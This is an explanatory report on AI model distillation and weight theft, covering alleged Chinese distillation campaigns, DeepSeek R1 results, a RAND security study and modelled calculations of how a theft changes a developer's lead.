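| DeepSeek | Since late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Answers from organised campaigns |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude, GPT | Millions of exchanges, for its Kimi models |
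| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Answers to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Not stated | Not stated | Written reasoning and data for reinforcement learning |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Not stated | Reasoning and coding ability |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Billions of tokens |

The agencies think the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had already called April's accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington is extending an old story about stolen intellectual property to distillation, which prepares the way for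 sanctions on models and algorithms.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the agencies work for a government that restricts chip sales to China, so both have an interest in the matter. Still, the accusations are specific about companies, dates and models, and the replies reported so far do not dispute those details. Chinese publications also provide some evidence that does not depend on American companies' records. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, found in the Chinese research literature a deliberate effort to distil leading models, some of it by researchers linked to the army. This makes the general charge more believable, but it can't show what any of the six companies did.

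The agencies go further and call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies develop models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that they infer this from the scale of the campaigns. The inference is doubtful. Many requests show that a company wanted the answers, but answers are cheap, so it might collect millions for a modest improvement. Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, points out that outsiders would find it hard to measure how much capability a company gained.

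The advisory also says that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the data it obtained by distillation. DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final training run of one model and excluded earlier research. Adding the price of the stronger model's answers would probably not raise the figure much. It would rise far more if it included what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data without a stronger model.

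A distiller depends on the leader's service, which gives the leader some control. Toner (2026), a policy researcher who testified to the US Senate, said that developers are getting better at detecting and preventing misuse, but have to weigh this against keeping their products easy to use. The three agencies suggest that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. The tactic would at least make a distiller less sure of its data. Someone with stolen weights does not have this problem, and can also query the model as much as their chips allow, read the probabilities of every token and see all of its reasoning.

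### How much skill the answers carry

DeepSeek published an unusually clear measurement of distillation when it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It used about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from R1, to train several smaller open-weight models. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports their results on the AIME mathematics exam and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

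| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled from R1 | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled from R1 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled from R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Not distilled, trained by reinforcement learning | 32 billion | 47.0% | 55.0% |

The 32-billion-parameter model scored about nine-tenths as high as R1 on the mathematics exam with a twentieth of the parameters. The smallest model scored only about a third as high as R1, although it was trained on the same examples. A developer trying to catch up therefore needs a capable model of its own before it can reproduce a better model's abilities through distillation.

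The last row of the table shows how much training the distillation saved. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training reinforces the behaviour that scores higher. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on the mathematics exam. A model of the same size trained on R1's solutions scored 72.6% without any reinforcement learning of its own, because those solutions reflected what R1 had already learned through reinforcement learning.

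DeepSeek's results probably overstate how well distillation would work for a rival. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, R1, so it had all of the model's reasoning and could select the solutions with correct answers. A rival could also check answers to mathematics problems, but it might not have the reasoning. The number of exchanges seems less of a limitation. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges are about 16 times the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used, although DeepSeek's own alleged 150,000 exchanges with Claude are less than a fifth of that 800,000.

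An earlier distillation experiment was much less successful. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Human raters thought the copies' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but on tests of knowledge and ability the copies had closed little of the gap, except on the kinds of task that the training answers covered well. They had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident style. The later success with R1 may be due to stronger starting models and to examples with step-by-step reasoning. Distillation seems to work best when the answers show how the work is done, and poorly for acquiring judgement that written answers barely reveal.

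Small losses of skill also matter more in long tasks than in exam questions. Suppose the leader's model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and the distilled model 98%, and that one mistake ruins the task. Over 100 steps, the chances of success are

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% and 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

Agents can often notice and correct their mistakes, but a distilled model may also be worse at this, because the solutions it learned from contain the teacher's mistakes rather than its own. To become reliable at long tasks, it has to practise them and learn from its own failures through reinforcement learning, using the follower's compute and practice tasks. DeepSeek similarly concluded from R1 that distillation is economical, but that going beyond the current limits may still take stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning.

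Distillation reduces the follower's need for compute without removing it. Epoch AI thinks the saving could be severalfold. If it were threefold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could do as much as if it had three-tenths. It would still have to wait for the leader to release each model. If a leader uses its best model internally for six months before selling it, the distiller starts at least six months behind, while a thief could take the weights the day training finished.

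In July 2026, Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the Jamestown Foundation reports that the release immediately drew accusations. If the claim is right, a company with far less compute had caught up with a leading public model without, as far as anyone knows, stealing its weights. But Moonshot also designed an unusual architecture for K3 and trained the model itself, so it is unclear how much Claude's answers contributed to the result. Anthropic could estimate this by training two copies of an older Kimi model, one with and one without the 3.4 million exchanges it says Moonshot collected, and comparing the results.

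## Expert judgement and models of how a lead changes after a theft

No theft of a leading model has been confirmed, so the remaining evidence on how a theft changes a lead consists of expert judgement and simple models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) collected the views of 20 experts for RAND. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten gave their views in writing. The experts judged whether attackers at five levels of ability could obtain a developer's algorithmic insights by various routes, and whether defences would stop them. The researchers converted the yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5 and compared attackers with defenders to see where protection was too weak.

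The experts worried most about employees, whom they expected to give away valuable methods in casual conversation, at conferences or after leaving the company. The experts thought someone could have learned the central idea of the transformer by overhearing a phone call.

The panel knew much more about security than about what a theft would be worth. Only one participant was an AI researcher, and the study did not try to measure the effect of losing any particular insight. The experts' views also varied with their backgrounds. Those from intelligence agencies mostly considered costly physical protection essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it was worth the money.

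### Weights compared with insights

The study also compares stolen weights with stolen insights, though this is the researchers' own analysis, which the experts did not rate. A thief can use copied weights at once without doing any research, while an insight is useful only for building models but can be applied to every one the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. A rival that had learned the technique before its publication could have improved each of its later models, provided it had the compute, data and engineers to train them.

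By one estimate, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A year's worth of insights was therefore worth 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times as much compute. A follower that is a year behind in insights and has a tenth of the leader's chips can do as much as the leader could with 1/28 of its chips. Stealing all of the leader's insights would raise that to a tenth, which is a large gain, but it wouldn't narrow the gap in chips. The gain would be smaller if the insights worked best at large scale, as many past ones did.

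The distinction between weights and insights is less sharp if the stolen model can do research, because the thief can then use it to help develop later models. The model can also do some of the engineering needed to use stolen insights.

A stolen insight still differs from a stolen model in that it records the result of experiments that have already been run. Suppose the leader tests 200 ideas in four months and finds one that works. A thief who learns which one it was only has to confirm it. A thief who steals the model can use it for skilled research but still has to run the tests. With a tenth of the leader's chips, this thief can test five ideas a month and will need about 20 months on average to find the right one, if the ideas are tried in random order. Better judgement about which ideas to try first would shorten the search. A follower short of chips may therefore gain more from the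 insight, which mainly saves compute, than from the model, which mainly saves skilled labour.

### Hoarded ideas and two accelerating cars

How long a lead lasts also depends on what the leader keeps secret. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else, even if progress was gradual and many projects shared in it. He thought that at several points in history the strongest country had been able to defeat the entire world of 30 years earlier. If AI made progress 10 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead might give the same advantage; if it made progress 100 times faster, a lead of about four months might be enough.

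The usual objection is that no project can innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a model in which each project can use its own secret ideas and everything its rivals publish. In a version with invented numbers, the leader finds 10 ideas a month and keeps them all secret. Nine rivals find 8 each and publish half, which makes 36 public ideas a month.

leader: 10 + 36 = 46 new ideas a month

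each rival: 4 + 36 = 40 new ideas a month

The rivals together find seven times as many ideas as the leader, but the leader's advantage over each rival still grows by six ideas a month and reaches 72 after a year.

In 2021 he pointed out that he had mistakenly treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time in his argument. Suppose two identical cars accelerate along a motorway ramp at 3 metres per second squared, one starting three seconds before the other. When the second car starts, the first is 13.5 metres ahead. Seven seconds later the first is 76.5 metres ahead, but the second is still three seconds behind. Similarly, when projects keep all their ideas secret, the leader gets further ahead in ideas while its lead in time stays the same.

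If most progress comes from public ideas, the lead in time can shrink. Kokotajlo compared this to a strong wind pushing both cars. In the invented example, the time a rival needs to catch up with the leader's present position is

72 ideas ÷ 40 ideas a month = 1.8 months

If research everywhere suddenly became ten times faster, the rival could cover those 72 ideas in about five days. The leader would then gain 60 ideas a month on the rival and be 792 ahead a year later, eleven times its lead when the speedup began. But the rival would be finding or reading 400 ideas a month, so it would be only two months behind, hardly longer than before the speedup.

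Which count is more useful depends on the purpose of the lead. A company that wants to sell its model before a competitor has an equal one cares about time. For a military advantage, the number of new techniques the other side lacks may matter more, and even a short lead could include many of them.

### How long the leads are now

Current measurements of the lead are mostly in months. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score and finds that Chinese models have averaged seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. In another Epoch AI comparison, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Since Kimi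 is Chinese, 93 days is also a recent estimate of the American lead over a leading Chinese model.

The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. Open-weight models are also further behind in some fields. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model matches closed models from six to seven months earlier in cybersecurity. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind across five fields.

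Comparisons of scores can suggest a much smaller lead. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a 2.7% difference between the top US and Chinese models in Stanford's AI Index. When Kimi K3 came out in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited its win over Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in front-end coding tests. A model can win on one kind of task and still be months behind overall. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the gap at four months or more, most likely six, and added that "the months are denser now".

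Task lengths show what he meant. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate that open models are 4.4 months behind. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every D months, they can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(4.4/D)

Mozilla estimates D at 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead makes the tasks 1.74 times as long. With METR's more recent figure of 3.6 months, the same lead would make them 2.3 times as long.

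These comparisons cover only models that people outside the company can test. If a developer is using a stronger model internally, its lead is longer than the comparisons show.

### Will leaks keep up with research?

Kokotajlo's model also depends on an assumption about secrecy. He expected research to become 10 to 100 times faster but leaks and successful spying to become only slightly more common, because the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of institutions. He cited the Soviet bomb, which came four years after the American one despite the spying. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought secrets were much harder to protect across a whole economy than in an AI project. He was not very confident in his assumption about secrecy, and said AI could make spying easier or harder.

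Copyable research skill weakens the assumption even if leaks do not become more common, because each leak can give away more. Suppose a spy passes on five ideas a year. That is about 4% of the leader's new ideas if it finds 120 a year, but only about 0.4% if it finds 1,200. By contrast, if a model has absorbed the skill of its developer's best researchers, stealing its weights gives the follower that skill all at once. The follower can then rediscover some of the secret ideas without further spying.

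A stolen copy of the weights still goes out of date, and it does so sooner when the leader's research is faster. If the leader finds 120 ideas a year, a six-month-old copy is 60 ideas behind, and at 1,200 a year it is 600 behind. To stay close to a leader whose research has become ten times faster, a thief would have to steal models about ten times as often or find ideas much faster itself. Under Kokotajlo's assumption, a leader therefore still keeps its lead if thefts are rare and the thief cannot do much research with what it has stolen.

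AI also changes who can leak secrets. An automated research team needs fewer people, so there are fewer employees for a spy to recruit. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools with access to many files may reveal information to staff who should not see it.

### A theft in February 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario that includes a theft of weights. In mid-2026, China's best developer is about six months behind the leader, a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence can steal the current model's weights or wait for a better model, but it thinks it may get only one chance, because OpenBrain will improve its security after a theft. It waits, and in February 2027 it steals Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms.

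In the scenario, the Chinese developer has the stolen model running by August and has trained it further. But the developer is two months behind OpenBrain and, mainly because it has less compute, is advancing half as fast. Its AI makes its algorithmic research 10 times as fast, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain, and the gap is expected to widen.

After six months at half OpenBrain's pace, the Chinese developer can be less than three months behind because OpenBrain is accelerating, like the cars in the earlier example. If OpenBrain's total progress since the theft grows with the square of time, it makes 36 units in six months and the Chinese developer makes 18. OpenBrain reached 18 units after about 4.2 months (√18), so the Chinese developer is about 1.8 months behind. Chinese spies in the scenario also keep passing on insights until August, which narrows the gap further.

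In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) explains the scenario's security assumptions, drawing partly on anonymous polls of security professionals. Dean expected American developers to reach level 3 on RAND's scale for weight security in 2026, and to need about another year and a government effort to reach level 5. Insights would be harder to protect than weights. Dean says stealing them takes about a million times less bandwidth, although the figures given, one kilobyte a month against two terabytes, differ by a factor of two billion. About 2,000 employees would have access to important recent insights in 2026, falling to about 200 in 2027 and then to 100 as AI took over the research.

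So far, events have been fairly close to the scenario:

| | Scenario | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's lag in mid-2026 | Six months | Four to nine months, on most estimates |
| Security of weights in 2026 | Level 3 | OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly at or just below level 3 |
| Effect of AI on the leader's research | Algorithmic progress doubles in pace by January 2027 | METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before |
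| China's developers | Start merging in mid-2026 | Moonshot and Z.ai still release their own models |
| Theft of a leading model | February 2027 | No publicly confirmed case |

The upper end of the estimate for China's lag comes from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. He said in June that the American lead was six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

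These matches make the scenario's starting point credible, but they do not test its account of a theft's effects. Its writers considered their forecasts through 2026 much better grounded than those for 2027. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to match people at most tasks, but expected that it would probably take longer.

### Fourteen months after a theft

An invented example separates the effect of getting the model from the effect of what the thief does with it. The leader starts 12 months ahead. The thief copies its latest model, which cuts the gap to zero on paper, but takes two months to get it running. After that, the thief advances at a fixed share of the leader's speed. The gap, in months of the leader's progress, is

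gap = d + (1 − r) × t

Here d is again the delay in getting the copy to run, r is the thief's speed as a share of the leader's, and t is the number of months since the copy started running. With a two-month delay, a thief working at half the leader's speed is 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 8 months behind after 12 months. At a tenth of the leader's speed, the gap is 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8 months, which is larger than before the theft.

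Catching up takes the thief longer than these figures, because it progresses more slowly than the leader. At half the leader's speed, the thief takes 16 months to cover eight months of the leader's progress. At a tenth of the speed, it takes 128 months, or more than ten years, to cover 12.8 months of progress.

The next table shows the gap 14 months after the first theft, or after the same time without one:

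| What the follower steals | Gap at half speed | Gap at a tenth of the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 months | 24.6 months |
| The latest model, once | 8 months | 12.8 months |
| A model already six months old, once | 14 months | 18.8 months |
| The latest model, and its successor 12 months later | 2 months | 2 months |

A single theft gains the thief 11 or 12 months in this example, but the gap then grows again. It returns to 12 months after 22 months at half speed, and after 13 months at a tenth of the speed. Repeated thefts limit this growth. If the thief steals the latest model every year and keeps improving the old copy while setting up the new one, the gap moves between 2 and 8 months at half speed. With a theft every six months, the gap never exceeds 5 months at half speed or 7.4 months at a tenth of the speed. A thief that can keep stealing therefore has much less need to do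 good research, so it matters whether the first theft leads the developer to improve its security.

The calculation so far assumes that the theft doesn't change the thief's speed. Suppose instead that the thief was advancing at a quarter of the leader's speed, and that using the stolen model for research raises this to half. Without the theft, the gap after 14 months would be 22.5 months. Having the model reduces it to 11 months, and the faster research reduces it by another 3. A year later, the faster research has saved 6 months in total. Most of the benefit in the first year therefore comes from having the model itself, but the benefit from faster research keeps growing as long as the thief stays faster than it would have been without the model.

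The 12-month starting gap is long by current standards. If the follower can download a model that is only three months behind, stealing the latest public model and advancing at half speed during two months of set-up saves it only two months. A stolen model more than three months old would usually be no better than the free one. An unreleased model is a more valuable target. If the leader has a model six months ahead of the one it sells, the best download is nine months behind that model, and the same theft saves eight months instead of two.
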